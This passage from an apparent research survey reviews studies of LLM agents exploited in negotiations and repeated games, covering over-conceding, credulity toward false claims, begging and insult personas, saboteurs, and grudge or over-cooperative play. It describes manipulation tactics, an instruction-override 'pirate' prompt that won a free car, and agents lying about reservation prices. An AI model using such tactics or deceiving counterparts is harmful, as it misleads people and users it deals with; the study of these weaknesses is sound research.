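This pattern resembles the blind spots in Go, where the adversary that beat KataGo lost to amateurs. As in Go, a person of ordinary skill would avoid the mistake, since someone who knows what walking away is worth would not accept less. But nobody needed to train an adversary against Sonnet to find the failure. Tough is a one-sentence rule that was not designed for any particular target. The failure is also less narrow than the ring attack, which takes dozens of precise moves to set up, whereas any human negotiator may happen to be stubborn.

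The paper also contains an example in which the model miscounts the items it holds and values a bundle at 475 when it is worth about 7. It accepts the bundle and gives up an outside option of 201, losing about 194 when by its own valuation it would have gained 274. The model correctly compared the deal with its outside option but badly misjudged the deal's value. This is a different failure from over-conceding, although the outcome alone would look like an extreme case of it.

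The rate of bad acceptances can therefore include both surrenders and arithmetic errors, and a single example does not show how common each is. An adversary can exploit an agent that miscounts by making the sums difficult, without being stubborn, but an agent that is too eager to agree can lose even when the sums are easy. Smithline and colleagues found that more strategic guidance in the prompt reduced the most blatant mistakes, which is consistent with either explanation. The study appeared at a workshop in 2025, and its models are several generations old.

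### Begging and insults

Bianchi and colleagues also tested whether emotional tactics work. They used the late-2023 version of GPT-4, so their results are mainly of historical interest, but later researchers have reused the same kinds of persona, even as training opponents. One copy of GPT-4 played normally against another that either played normally or received instructions to adopt one of two personas. The "desperate" persona had to fake desperation and beg for more. The "cunning" persona had to be sly and humiliate and insult its opponent. Each pairing played 80 games in each of three settings: trading two kinds of resource, buying and selling an object, and an ultimatum game with several rounds of offers.

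Feigning desperation against GPT-4 raised a player's payoff by as much as 20 percent. A truly desperate counterpart has a poor outside option and will accept less, so a player who wants the best deal should hold firm. GPT-4 conceded more instead, even though it had been told to pursue its own gain. In a person, this would often be kindness, but an agent that bargains with its owner's money cannot verify that the distress is real.

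Insults had a different effect in the ultimatum game. The ordinary second player almost never got more than half of the $100, whereas the cunning one won 82 percent of the games that did not end in a tie. In one game, the target offered an even split, and the cunning player mocked the offer, demanded at least $70 and eventually got $65. When an ordinary GPT-4 agent was offered half, it noted privately that the offer was very generous and that it made sense to accept.

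But the cunning player's average payoff was about 49 dollars, the same as the ordinary player's. Its insults won it larger shares in some games but ended others with no deal, which left both sides with nothing. If it had received 65 dollars in every deal, an average of 49 would mean that about one game in four failed. Counting wins therefore overstates the persona's advantage in that game, although its average payoff did rise in the other two. It also leaves out the target's losses from failed games, because those games end in a tie.

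GPT-4 appeared to concede even without pressure in the buying and selling games. Bianchi and colleagues varied the seller's cost between 20 and 40 and the buyer's limit between 60 and 80, and found a correlation of 0.72 between the seller's first price and the final one. They attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one hears. Some of the correlation may also arise because a seller with higher costs has reason to ask for more at the start and accept a smaller discount.

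When the object was worth ten times as much to the buyer as it cost the seller, the buyer answered the seller's first price with a *higher* one in 41 percent of games, compared with 11 percent in the ordinary setting. Telling the buyer to be self-interested made no significant difference. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 treated meeting in the middle as the purpose of negotiating, and so moved towards a midpoint even when it was above the seller's price.

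In a further test, the seller valued the object at 60 and the buyer at 40, so no price could benefit both and the right result was no sale. The models traded anyway, at prices above 40, so each buyer paid more than the object was worth to it. This is a dominated choice, and the buyers made it although nobody had begged, threatened or lied. Agents too eager to close a deal also appear in later work. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which simulates consumer markets with agents on both sides, reports overspending and unreasonable deals, as well as large differences in the prices that different models get for their users.

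However, GPT-4 did not concede equally in every game. In the classic ultimatum game, it accepted almost any offer above zero, which is the best choice in theory. Bianchi and colleagues then added a turn at the start, which does not change the best choice in the last turn. In this version, GPT-4 rejected low offers more often the less fair they were. It sometimes named the ultimatum game when reasoning about the classic version, so it may have remembered the textbook answer without being able to apply it to a slightly different game. The size of the sum also mattered. When the players had ten billion dollars to split, the first player ended up with almost 79 percent. People also reject unequal offers less often when the stakes are high.

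### Greedy players and saboteurs in a group

In a negotiation among more than two parties, an agent can give way to one counterpart even though others would support it in refusing. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) studies such cases with a role-play exercise adapted from negotiation courses. Six parties discuss a building project, such as a coastal sports centre. They include the company that proposes it, a ministry that can veto it, environmentalists and a workers' union. They have to settle five issues, whose options combine into 720 possible deals. Each party has a secret score for every option and a minimum total that it must reach. A deal passes if it meets the minimums of at least five parties, including the company and the ministry. In the basic version, 55 deals would pass. After 24 turns of discussion, the company makes the final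 proposal.

In the baseline, the researchers told all agents to seek a balanced deal. They then told one or two agents to be greedy, which meant maximizing their own score while still aiming for an agreement. In other runs, one agent was a saboteur that preferred no deal at all and tried to isolate another party. The other agents knew nothing of these instructions. With GPT-4 in every role and 20 runs per version, the results were as follows:

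| Version | Games with a successful final deal |
|---|---|
| All seek a balanced deal | 81% |
| Two greedy parties that stand to benefit from the project | 65% |
| Saboteur that picks its own victim | 63% |
| Saboteur with an assigned victim | 58% |
| One greedy party that wants limits on the project | 57% |
| Greedy company | 27% |

The greedy agents sometimes gained at the expense of the others. In one game, all parties converged on a deal that gave the greedy agent its highest possible score. In another, the company, which needed at least 55 points, proposed a deal worth 49 to itself to accommodate everyone else. Abdelnabi and colleagues describe this as over-compromising, but the company's private calculation suggests it was gambling on unanimous support. If all six parties agreed, it would receive 10 extra points, raising its score to 59.

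Poor arithmetic explains little of the damage in these games. Only 1.4 percent of GPT-4's proposals in the baseline fell below its own minimum, compared with 19 percent for GPT-3.5, which often matched options with the wrong scores. A lower success rate is not the same as exploitation, because in many failed games the greedy agent got no deal either. The company's greed, for example, cut the success rate by two-thirds, and the company gained nothing in the games that failed.

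The saboteur's results overstate its influence somewhat. Since it never wants a deal, the researchers required deals to satisfy all five remaining parties, whereas a baseline deal could leave one of the ordinary parties unsatisfied. Other agents also often noticed that the saboteur's proposals differed from everyone else's and sided with the majority. An assigned victim fared worse, especially when the saboteur wanted some of the same things as the company and the ministry, whose consent every deal needed. The saboteur could then present an attack on the victim as support for those two parties. In such games, the company's final proposals gave the victim a lower score.

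### Strong models against weak ones

In the experiments of Davidson and colleagues, a stronger model did not reliably get the better of a weaker one, which suggests that concessions do not come only from a lack of skill. Five models negotiated against one another on one or two issues, with at most ten rounds to agree and a payoff of zero if they failed. When the players divided a fixed amount on a single issue and reached a deal, GPT-3.5 averaged 61 percent of the available payoff and GPT-4 only 46 percent. GPT-3.5 also led in almost every other category. GPT-4 did best at finding agreements that served both sides when their interests were compatible, and it followed instructions more closely than the other models, so its failure was not general. The comparison is rough because the high cost of GPT-4 limited it to about 15 runs per experiment on average.

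A weaker opponent can also do damage by being confused. In a game that Bianchi and colleagues describe, GPT-4 offered GPT-3.5 a fair split, and GPT-3.5 replied with a trade that the rules made impossible. GPT-4 pointed out the mistake twice, but as it did so it worsened its own offer until it was giving away most of its money. In another game, GPT-3.5 asked Claude 2.1 to pay 10 dollars in exchange for 30, and Claude accepted although it had no money. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that an adversary could make such errors on purpose. Unlike stubbornness or begging, this tactic would work by overloading the target with corrections rather than by giving it a reason to yield.

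Models have since become much better negotiators. *PieArena* (2026) finds that the leading agents bargain at the level of MBA students. The order that Davidson and colleagues observed also no longer holds in general. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, the change from fair to exploitative play by stronger agents occurs among current leading models. The stronger agents' advantage varies in size by game and is steadier in treaty negotiations than in dividing items or setting a shared budget. Letting a model reason longer before answering does not reliably improve its results.

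A model that does well against a weaker one may still be exploited by a counterpart chosen for that purpose, and the evidence on recent models is less reassuring on this point. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) reran the three games of NegotiationArena with leading models of the time. Models with better general reasoning did not converge on a stable equilibrium strategy, although game theory might suggest they would.

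The 2026 workshop paper *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* comes closer to a direct test because it includes adversarial opponents. It finds that agents over-concede, stay too close to the first number mentioned and give way under strategic pressure, and that the outcomes often waste part of the joint gains. Bianchi and colleagues found the same faults in GPT-4. The published abstract gives no model names or effect sizes, so it supports the claim that over-conceding has persisted but can't be used to estimate how much agents still lose by it.

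## Believing what the counterpart says

An agent can also accept a bad deal because the counterpart has told it something false. Credulity means accepting a counterpart's unverified claims even though the counterpart has a motive to mislead. A credulous agent may act sensibly on its false belief, whereas an over-conceding agent may recognize that a deal is bad and still accept it.

### A buyer who hears a false cost

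Suppose the bicycle seller, who would take 60 dollars, says that it paid 90 and cannot go lower. The buyer, who would pay up to 100, agrees to 90 and gets a surplus of 10, half of what it would get at the midpoint of 80. A credulous buyer pays because it thinks 90 is the lowest price it can get. An over-conceding buyer suspects that the seller would take less, but pays because the seller keeps insisting. Showing the buyer the real receipt would show which kind of buyer it is, because a credulous buyer would then hold out for a lower price and an over-conceding buyer would still give in.

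Paying 90 may also be the right choice. Suppose the buyer can either accept 90 or insist on 80, and a seller who truly cannot go below 90 would walk away at 80. Accepting earns the buyer 10, while insisting earns 20 if the seller's claim is false and nothing if it is true, so the buyer should accept whenever the claim is more likely true than false. That depends on how many sellers lie. Suppose one seller in five really cannot go below 90. If half of the others would falsely claim the same, only 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one-third, of the sellers who make the claim are truthful, and the buyer should insist on 80. If only a tenth of the others would lie, 71 percent are truthful, and the buyer should pay 90. An agent is therefore credulous to the degree that it gives a claim more weight than the speaker's motives justify.

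### Disarming next to an aggressor

An early example comes from Welfare Diplomacy, the board game in which Mukobi and colleagues measured exploitability in 2023. The map has 34 territories that count, called supply centres. In spring and fall, the seven players exchange private messages and then move their units, which are armies and fleets. In winter they may build or disband units, but they can't have more units than centres. Each player then receives one welfare point for every centre it holds beyond its number of units, so a player with five centres and two armies earns three points. In most of the experiments the game ended after ten years, and each player's only goal was to collect as many points as possible. Keeping armies therefore lowers a player's score, but a player without any is easy to invade.

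A player can safely disarm and trust its neighbours if it responds when one of them breaks the peace. Mukobi and colleagues proved that in a simplified version of the game with at least six players, everyone disarming early is an equilibrium, as long as the others rearm and seize the territory of anyone who attacks. Everyone earns more the earlier they all disarm. The proof fails if they disarm two years before the end, because the others then have too little time to retaliate.

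To test whether language models would respond, the researchers used the adversary described earlier, which played as an ordinary GPT-4 agent at first and later switched to a trained conquest policy. It disarmed again once it held more than ten centres or two years remained. Written as a formula, their measure of exploitability is:

E = max over *C* of min over *i* in *C* of [*u*ᵢ(*C* attacks) − *u*ᵢ(nobody attacks)]

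*C* is the set of seats that adversaries occupy, and *u*ᵢ is the score of seat *i*. The bracket is an adversary's gain from attacking, the minimum is the gain of the less successful member of a pair, and the maximum is the best result among the five sets the researchers tried. Most games used more than three million prompt tokens, so the ordinary scores average only five games. The published error bars are too narrow because they leave out chance variation in the attacks, each of which the researchers ran only once.

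A single adversary was able to profit from the other six players. Mukobi and colleagues describe the agents' outputs as "extremely dovish and credulous", and their transcripts suggest that these are different failures. In two games, an agent held beliefs that the board plainly contradicted. In the first, Germany was the adversary and had just captured one of England's home centres, but England's private reasoning still included Germany among the powers upholding their non-aggression pacts. In the second, Russia took every centre Turkey had, but Turkey still listed Russia as a peaceful ally and concluded that its own strategy had maximized its points.

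Other agents recognized the danger but still disarmed or held their positions. Austria noted Germany's aggression and admitted that disbanding its last unit was risky, but disbanded it for the extra point. Germany, one of the targets in the second game, recognized that France and Russia were moving aggressively, but held its units in place to signal peace and relied on allies it had made no plans with. This is closer to over-conceding than to credulity. The transcripts come from two games in which the adversaries did especially well, so they do not show how common each failure was.

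The early trust was reasonable. In games among GPT-4 agents, the adversary's first messages came from the same model and instructions as everyone else's, so they could not have revealed it as the adversary. The mistake was to keep trusting it after the invasion. This looks a little like KataGo's confidence in a ring of stones that is about to be captured, but most of the models were not strong players to begin with, and the adversary had never trained against its targets. In games against copies of themselves, many of the models did no better on the researchers' measure of joint welfare than players who moved at random.

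### Tricking a car seller

People can deliberately mislead a language model with much less effort. In *Negotiating with LLMs*, Schneider, Haag and Chandra Kruse (2023) invited visitors at a public event to buy a used car from GPT-3.5. The researchers instructed the model to maximize the price and negotiate hard, and told it that similar cars sold for $10,000 to $50,000. The model always opened at $45,000. The visitors also knew the price range and could say whatever they liked.

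In 41 negotiations, the average price was about 21,700 dollars, with a standard deviation of 11,300. About one buyer in ten negotiated a price below 10,000 dollars, and one got the car for free. Several of the lowest prices came after buyers complained about made-up defects, such as rust, torn seats or a missing airbag. In the debriefing, some participants said the model would believe anything that was not outright implausible.

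In one exchange, a buyer wrote that without an airbag the car was worth only its scrap value, and the model offered it for 3,000 dollars. When the buyer pasted the same sentence again, the model lowered the price to 2,000. The model may have made the first cut because it believed the claim, but the second was a concession, because the model had already accepted that there was no airbag and had learned nothing new. Another buyer made no claims and typed only numbers, and the model came down from 40,000 to 30,000 in three messages.

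The study is weaker evidence of credulity than it seems, because the model's instructions didn't give the make, age or condition of the car it was selling. It made up a BMW for one buyer and an Audi for another. A buyer's claim that the airbag was missing contradicted nothing in the instructions, and in a role-play either side may add facts. A seller with a data sheet could have checked the claim.

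A buyer in the trial phase went further by changing the setting, claiming that the car was for a holiday in Vietnam, where worn-out vehicles supposedly sold for very little. The model eventually suggested a price worth about 21 dollars. The buyer then asked to leave out the tyres and deduct 400 Swiss francs for them, and the model agreed to hand over the car and pay the buyer 379 francs. The false story only partly explains this outcome, because the model also failed to notice that a seller should not pay someone to take its car.

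Schneider and colleagues also list falsely accusing the model of an error as a tactic. In their own tests, they told the model that it had mixed up who was paying whom, and it apologized and agreed to give the buyer 37,000 dollars. Only one of the visitors pointed out an error, and that visitor was right, because the model had called 20,000 the middle of a range from 15,000 to 20,000. The visitor who got the car for free told the model to ignore its instructions and become a kind-hearted pirate who must give away the car to save the world. That attack works mainly by replacing the agent's instructions, a security problem that also exists outside bargaining.

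### Misled agents that still got the better deal

*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) tests newer models and measures what they earn and how readily they trust. A buyer and a seller haggle over one of ten cheap goods, such as rice, salt or bananas. In each of up to six rounds, both submit a price and a message at the same time. Once the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices.

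The researchers varied what the agents knew about each other's reservation price. In the first condition, both knew it exactly. In the second, only the seller knew it, in the third, only the buyer, and in the fourth, neither did. An uninformed agent received only the range from which the computer had drawn the other side's price. For rice, the seller's lowest price lay between 1.20 and 2.10 dollars and the buyer's highest between 2.10 and 3.00, so a profitable deal always existed. Five models each played 80 games per condition against copies of themselves.

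GPT-5.2 then rated the conversations on two scales from 0 to 4. For honesty, 0 means lying outright about one's reservation price, 1 means making misleading claims, 2 means withholding information, and 4 means helping the other side against one's own interest. For credulity, 0 means ignoring or questioning everything, 2 means judging claims critically, 3 means tending to trust without pushing back, and 4 means trusting even against one's own interest.

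The informed agents misled their counterparts, with average honesty scores between 1.0 and 1.3. The uninformed agents scored slightly above the middle of the credulity scale, and yet they took most of the surplus:

| Model | Uninformed buyer's share of surplus | Buyer's credulity | Uninformed seller's share of surplus | Seller's credulity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 2.58 | 68% | 2.59 |
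| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 2.28 | 64% | 2.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 2.25 | 62% | 2.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 2.31 | 67% | 2.51 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 2.48 | 64% | 2.69 |

When both sides knew everything, buyers got 50 to 56 percent of the surplus. Every model therefore did better in both roles when it didn't know the other side's limit. In the related bargaining games that theorists have solved, the informed side captures most of the surplus.

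The offers explain the reversal. The next table shows the share of the surplus that each side demanded, averaged over all five models. If a demand is above 100 percent, the other side would lose money by accepting it.

| Agent | First demand | Last demand |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer, both sides informed | 88% | 52% |
| Uninformed buyer | 129% | 64% |
| Informed buyer facing an uninformed seller | 80% | 31% |
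| Seller, both sides informed | 88% | 45% |
| Uninformed seller | 146% | 63% |
| Informed seller facing an uninformed buyer | 82% | 32% |

Uninformed agents typically opened about a fifth of the way into the other side's range, measured from the end that favored them. A rice buyer, for example, would start near 1.38 dollars. If the seller's true limit is 1.60, the seller can't accept that offer, but the buyer doesn't know this. About two-thirds of uninformed agents opened beyond the other side's limit, compared with 5 to 7 percent of agents in the full-information games. They then conceded more than informed agents did, but their opening offers were so extreme that they still finished ahead. Informed agents made slightly less aggressive opening offers than usual and settled for about a third of the surplus, as if knowing that a deal was possible were enough.

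This also shows why an agent can sound credulous without getting a worse deal. In one game, a buyer told a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that most stores sold a six-pack of water for well under 4 dollars, although its own instructions put the market price at 4.88. The seller did not dispute the claim, and the judge gave it a 3 for credulity. But the seller had opened at 4.75 and still sold at 4.10, above the price the buyer had claimed, which earned it 58 percent of the surplus.

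A lie that precedes a bad deal did not necessarily cause it. In a game where neither side knew the other's limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller would have accepted as little as 1.32 dollars for a loaf of bread. It told the buyer that 1.50 barely covered the flour and the time, and two rounds later that it could not go below 2.30. They traded at 2.30, which gave the seller 74 percent of the surplus. The second lie cannot have influenced that price, because both sides submit their offers at the same time and the buyer had already bid 2.30 when the message arrived. The first lie may have influenced it, or the buyer may have been moving towards the middle anyway.

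A better test is to remove the messages, which the researchers did with GPT-5.2. Without messages, the share of the surplus that uninformed buyers received fell from 68 to 60 percent. It should have risen if the informed sellers' misleading messages had been working. For uninformed sellers, removing the messages made no significant difference. On average, then, reading misleading messages from another copy of itself did not leave GPT-5.2 worse off.

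The credulity scores are less certain than the prices. A second judge, GLM 5.2, scored three models just below the middle of the scale when they played uninformed buyers. The two judges agreed much less about credulity than about honesty, and a human rater checked only 20 games. "Mildly credulous" fairly describes the scores, but "roughly neutral" would also be defensible for buyers.

More importantly, each model played against a copy of itself, and neither side was trying to find a weakness. The informed copy turned out to be an easy opponent. An adversary that knew the buyer's limit could ignore the extreme opening, keep its price just below that limit and wait for the deadline. The experiment doesn't test how an uninformed agent would respond to that. Being uninformed also isn't an advantage for every model. It didn't help the smaller Qwen3-8B before the researchers trained it for profit,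 and that training also made the model less honest.

Some newer models use what they know more aggressively. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, had ten models bargain with copies of themselves over a single good. They scored each deal by how evenly it divided the surplus. An even split scores 1, a split of 80 to 20 scores 0.64, a split of 95 to 5 scores 0.19, and no deal scores 0. In one condition, the agents knew only whether a profitable price existed. In another, both knew each other's exact limit. With exact knowledge and up to six messages, GPT-6 Sol's average rose from 0.71 to 0.83, while Grok 4.7's fell from 0.71 to 0.17 and GPT-5.1's fell from 0.77 to 0.57. The final message could only accept or reject, so whoever made the last offer could demand nearly everything, much as in an ultimatum game. Both sides had the same information, so this does not directly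 test an informed agent against an uninformed one, but it suggests that the soft play in *Used Car Salesbots?* is specific to certain models and that an uninformed agent can't count on it.

### When trust costs money

In bargaining, a false claim does harm only if it changes an offer. When prices are fixed, the buyer can only buy or refuse, so a trusting buyer's losses depend directly on how often sellers lie. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built TruthMarketTwin, a simulated online market where these losses can be calculated. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all built on the older model GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. Sellers chose whether to make good or poor items and how to advertise them, and buyers learned the true quality only after paying.

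| Item | Seller's cost | Price | Value to buyer | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, advertised as good | $4 | $8 | $12 | $4 | $4 |
| Poor, advertised as poor | $2 | $3 | $4 | $1 | $1 |
| Poor, advertised as good | $2 | $8 | $4 | $6 | −$4 |

The buyers' instructions warned them that advertisements could be misleading, and the buyers could see how earlier customers had rated each seller. They still bought every item the sellers listed. They may have done so without believing the advertisements, because their instructions also told them to buy something each round and they had plenty of money.

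Trusting the advertisements was also profitable on average against these sellers. If a fraction *q* of the items advertised as good are fakes, a buyer gains an average of 4(1 − *q*) − 4*q* = 4 − 8*q* dollars from each one, so buying is profitable as long as fewer than half are fake. In the market that relied on ratings alone, buyers made about 357 purchases per run, 46 of them fakes, and gained 776 dollars in total. Unless sellers passed off good items as poor, those totals imply that about one in six of the items advertised as good was a fake. At that rate, a buyer gained an average of about 2.60 dollars from each item advertised as good.

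But the buyers were far more exploitable than this result suggests. Since prices were fixed regardless of ratings, a seller could cheat every time without losing a customer. A seller's budget of 18 dollars per round paid for either four good items, for a profit of 16 dollars, or nine fakes, for a profit of 54 dollars. If all ten sellers had sold only fakes and the buyers had kept buying as many as they could afford, the buyers would have lost 280 dollars per round instead of gaining about 78. Lei and colleagues point out that a buyer who expected sellers to cheat whenever cheating was more profitable would refuse every item advertised as good and buy only the cheap ones.

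The buyers' trust was thus harmless because the sellers cheated much less than they could have, probably in part because they were told that good ratings might attract more buyers. But the buyers never penalized sellers for cheating, and the prospect of losing future buyers would not deter a seller in the last round. When interviewed, every seller said it would switch to poor goods if the current round were the last. An adversary would not need to be told this to start cheating, and some trained adversaries have learned to misstate the rules of the game to their targets.

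Another version of the market let sellers attach a warrant, a deposit of 8 dollars on each item advertised as good. A buyer who received a fake could pay 1 dollar to challenge the seller and collect the deposit. The buyer then ended up 3 dollars ahead instead of 4 behind, and the seller lost 2 dollars instead of earning 6. A warranted claim deserves more trust than a bare advertisement because it costs a liar money. Fakes fell from 46 to 14 per run, and the buyers' total gain nearly doubled to 1,485 dollars.

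The buyers were still no more careful. They could have refused expensive items without a warrant, but they again bought everything. A dishonest seller could therefore have left the warrant off and kept its 6 dollars on every fake. The improvement came from how GPT-4o sellers reacted to the new rules, and a seller trained to exploit these buyers might well have reacted differently.

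## Repeated matrix games: too trusting, too unforgiving or too predictable

The buyers in that simulated market kept buying from sellers who had already cheated. In a repeated matrix game, the other side's past moves are usually the only information a player has about them. The players normally can't talk, so an agent loses only through its choice of moves, not by believing a lie or giving in to begging. The payoff table shows exactly how much each move loses.

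### What the counterpart gains

A strategy can fail in a repeated game in three ways. It can keep cooperating with a player who keeps defecting. It can respond to a single defection by defecting for the rest of the game, which is called grim trigger. Or it can follow a pattern that the other player learns to predict. The other player gains from endless cooperation and from predictable play.

In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, grim trigger is exactly as hard to exploit as tit-for-tat, because the counterpart's best response to either is to defect only in the last round, for a gain of 2 points. But if the counterpart defects in the first round, grim trigger defects in every later round, and the counterpart can do no better than defect as well. The counterpart then finishes with 14 points and the target with 9, instead of 30 each, a loss of 16 points for the counterpart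 and 21 for the target. Against tit-for-tat, the counterpart could have restored cooperation by cooperating in round two while the target retaliated, and both would have finished with 29.

Provoking an unforgiving player is therefore sabotage rather than exploitation, because both the target and the counterpart earn less. It makes sense only for someone with interests outside the game, such as a competitor who wants a firm's supply contract to collapse. An accidental defection can do the same damage. A test would miss this weakness if it relied on an adversary selected only for its own income, like the one Wang, Politi and colleagues evolved for their ultimatum game, because that adversary would discard such an opening move.

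### A grudge that paid

The best-known example of an unforgiving model is now dated. It comes from *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), which tested GPT-4 and four other models from 2022 and 2023. In its prisoner's dilemma, each player earned 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 10 and the other player earned nothing. Both players knew the game would last ten rounds. The models answered with a single token, so they could not reason before moving.

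One scripted opponent defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 began by cooperating, and after that one defection it never cooperated again. The payoffs give the following totals for this and other ways of playing:

| GPT-4's play against this opponent | GPT-4's total | Opponent's total |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates once, then always defects (observed) | 90 | 10 |
| Always defects | 95 | 5 |
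| Cooperates, defects once, then cooperates again | 74 | 74 |
| Always cooperates | 72 | 82 |

GPT-4 therefore earned more by continuing to defect than it would have by forgiving. The scripted opponent kept cooperating through nine defections, which few real opponents would do. If the opponent had defected in those rounds too, GPT-4 would have ended with 45 points instead of the 80 that steady mutual cooperation earns.

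When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that the opponent would defect only once, it defected in all ten rounds, which is the best response, so it had not simply misread the situation. When they told it instead that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it forgave the defection and, in their 2023 preprint, started cooperating again in round three. Telling it this protects both sides from an accidental defection, but would also help an adversary who planned to defect occasionally and pass it off as a mistake.

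GPT-4 did worse in a coordination game. Two players want to attend the same event, but one prefers football and the other ballet. If they both choose football, GPT-4 earns 10 points and its partner 7. If they both choose ballet, the amounts are reversed, and if they choose differently, both earn nothing. GPT-4 played ten rounds with a script that alternated between football and ballet, as people often do when they play this game repeatedly. GPT-4 chose football every time, so their choices matched in only five rounds. GPT-4 earned 50 points and the script 35. If GPT-4 had taken turns too, each would have earned 85.

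This isn't exploitation either, since the script lost more than GPT-4 did. Always choosing football can even work well in this game. If the partner gave in and always chose football too, GPT-4 would earn 100 points and the partner would earn 70, which is more than the alternating script earned. But GPT-4 kept choosing football even though it could predict that the script would not give in. When asked to forecast the script's moves, it got the pattern right from round five. It began to take turns when the researchers had it forecast the script's move before each of its own. In a further experiment, 195 people each played both games against one version of GPT-4. People who faced the forecasting version scored more in the coordination game, but about the same in the prisoner's dilemma.

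### Cooperating with those who defect

Other models of the period erred in the opposite direction. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability α. They varied α from 0 to 1 and repeated every game 100 times.

Because these opponents never react to the model's moves, cooperating always earns it less than defecting would. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the difference is 1 point if the opponent defects and 2 if it cooperates, an average of 1 + α per round, where α is the probability that the opponent cooperates. The model can't rule out retaliation at the outset, so it is still sensible to cooperate with an opponent that nearly always cooperates, but much harder to justify cooperating with one that mostly defects.

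GPT-3.5 cooperated in 20 to 40 percent of rounds even when its opponent defected more often than not. With the same payoffs, cooperating this often against an opponent that always defects would lower its score by 0.2 to 0.4 points per round and raise the opponent's by four times as much. Llama 2 almost never cooperated when its opponent's probability of cooperating was 0.4 or less, but became much more cooperative once that probability passed about 0.6. Llama 3 was the hardest to take advantage of. It cooperated almost every time with the opponent that always cooperated, but in fewer than 30 percent of rounds with every other opponent. Fontana and colleagues conclude that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more cooperative than people, but they compared the models with published results from other experiments, not with people who had faced the same opponents.

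The researchers found a more striking failure while setting up the experiment. They had Llama 2 play a constant defector and showed it the full history of the game. It learned to defect within five to ten rounds, as it should, but soon began cooperating more again, and after about round 50 it cooperated all the time. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Llama 2 would score 50 points less over fifty rounds of this than if it had kept defecting, and the defector would score 200 more. When the researchers showed Llama 2 only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. They used this shorter memory for their main results, which therefore don't show the problem.

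An ordinary ten-round test would have missed this fault too. It resembles a blind spot in that the player copes well at first but fails badly in a situation the opponent can bring about. But the opponent can do this by defecting for a hundred rounds, without any search or training. The other two models did not have this fault.

Small open models still cooperate readily. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) tested five of them over 100 rounds, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt called the two actions blue and yellow and never mentioned the prisoner's dilemma. In one condition, the model played the same partner throughout. In the other, the researchers told it that its partner would change, and it played an agent with no memory. The human figures come from an earlier experiment with the same payoffs.

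| Player | Cooperation, same partner | Cooperation, changing partners | Points, same partner | Points, changing partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 300 | 300 |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% | 289 | 270 |
| Phi Mini MoE | 28% | 50% | 177 | 248 |
| People (average) | 56% | 29% | 212 | 157 |

Qwen earned 300 points with the same partner, the most that two players can each earn by cooperating. That score doesn't show how Qwen would treat a defector, because two tit-for-tat players would also cooperate in every round, and so would two players that anyone could exploit.

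The condition with changing partners is more informative. A partner without memory can't reward cooperation or punish defection, so each round is effectively a separate game in which cooperating earns exactly 1 point less than defecting, whatever the partner does. Qwen therefore gave up 100 points over the game, Gemma 88 and Phi 50, while the average person gave up about 29. People cooperated about half as often with changing partners as with a fixed one, but Llama and Phi cooperated more. However, Gao and Raffo ran only one game of 100 rounds per model and condition, and no opponent tried to take advantage of the models.

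*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) tested language models against a much wider range of opponents, in a tournament with 240 classical strategies and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Games either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5 percent chance of ending after each round. The models did at least as well as the best classical strategies. They usually cooperated first, retaliated when provoked and forgave later.

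The scores in this study are hard to use. Singh and colleagues report an average payoff of 4.25 for a model that cooperated in 81 percent of rounds. With these payoffs, such a player can't average more than about 3.4 per round, even if its opponent always cooperates. Only ten people took part, and the paper contradicts itself on whether models or people adapt faster when an opponent changes strategy. The paper's count of wins is also a weak measure of good play. Tit-for-tat never outscores its opponent in a match, because it never defects more often than the opponent does, but it won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments around 1980.

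One of its observations is relevant to exploitation, though. When a cooperative opponent switched to defecting, the models' cooperation rate fell by about 20 percent and then slowly recovered. If the opponent was still defecting during the recovery, the models were making a milder version of Llama 2's mistake.

### Labels, stories and the end of the game

An agent's trust or hostility may depend on how the experimenters describe the game. Akata and colleagues tested this by changing the order of the options, the letters that stood for them and the units of payment. GPT-4 remained unforgiving in nearly all versions of the game. Mutual cooperation after the first defection stayed at or below 10 percent in every version except two that paid in coins. In the coordination game, GPT-4 did not take turns in any version.

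Weaker models were far more sensitive to option order. Several small open models chose whichever option came first in the prompt more than 95 percent of the time, so the researchers left them out of the main experiments. A counterpart who knew the order could predict almost every move these models made without seeing any earlier play.

*Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* reports that GPT-4 cooperated in a one-round prisoner's dilemma framed as a matter between friends. The lack of future rounds normally removes the reason to cooperate, but GPT-4 reasoned that it should cooperate because it would have no later chance to repair the damage of a defection. A counterpart who can choose how to describe the relationship may therefore be able to obtain cooperation without changing any payoffs.

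GPT-4 did not change its play in the last round, even though its opponent could no longer retaliate. It also did not change its play when the researchers varied the chance that the game would continue.

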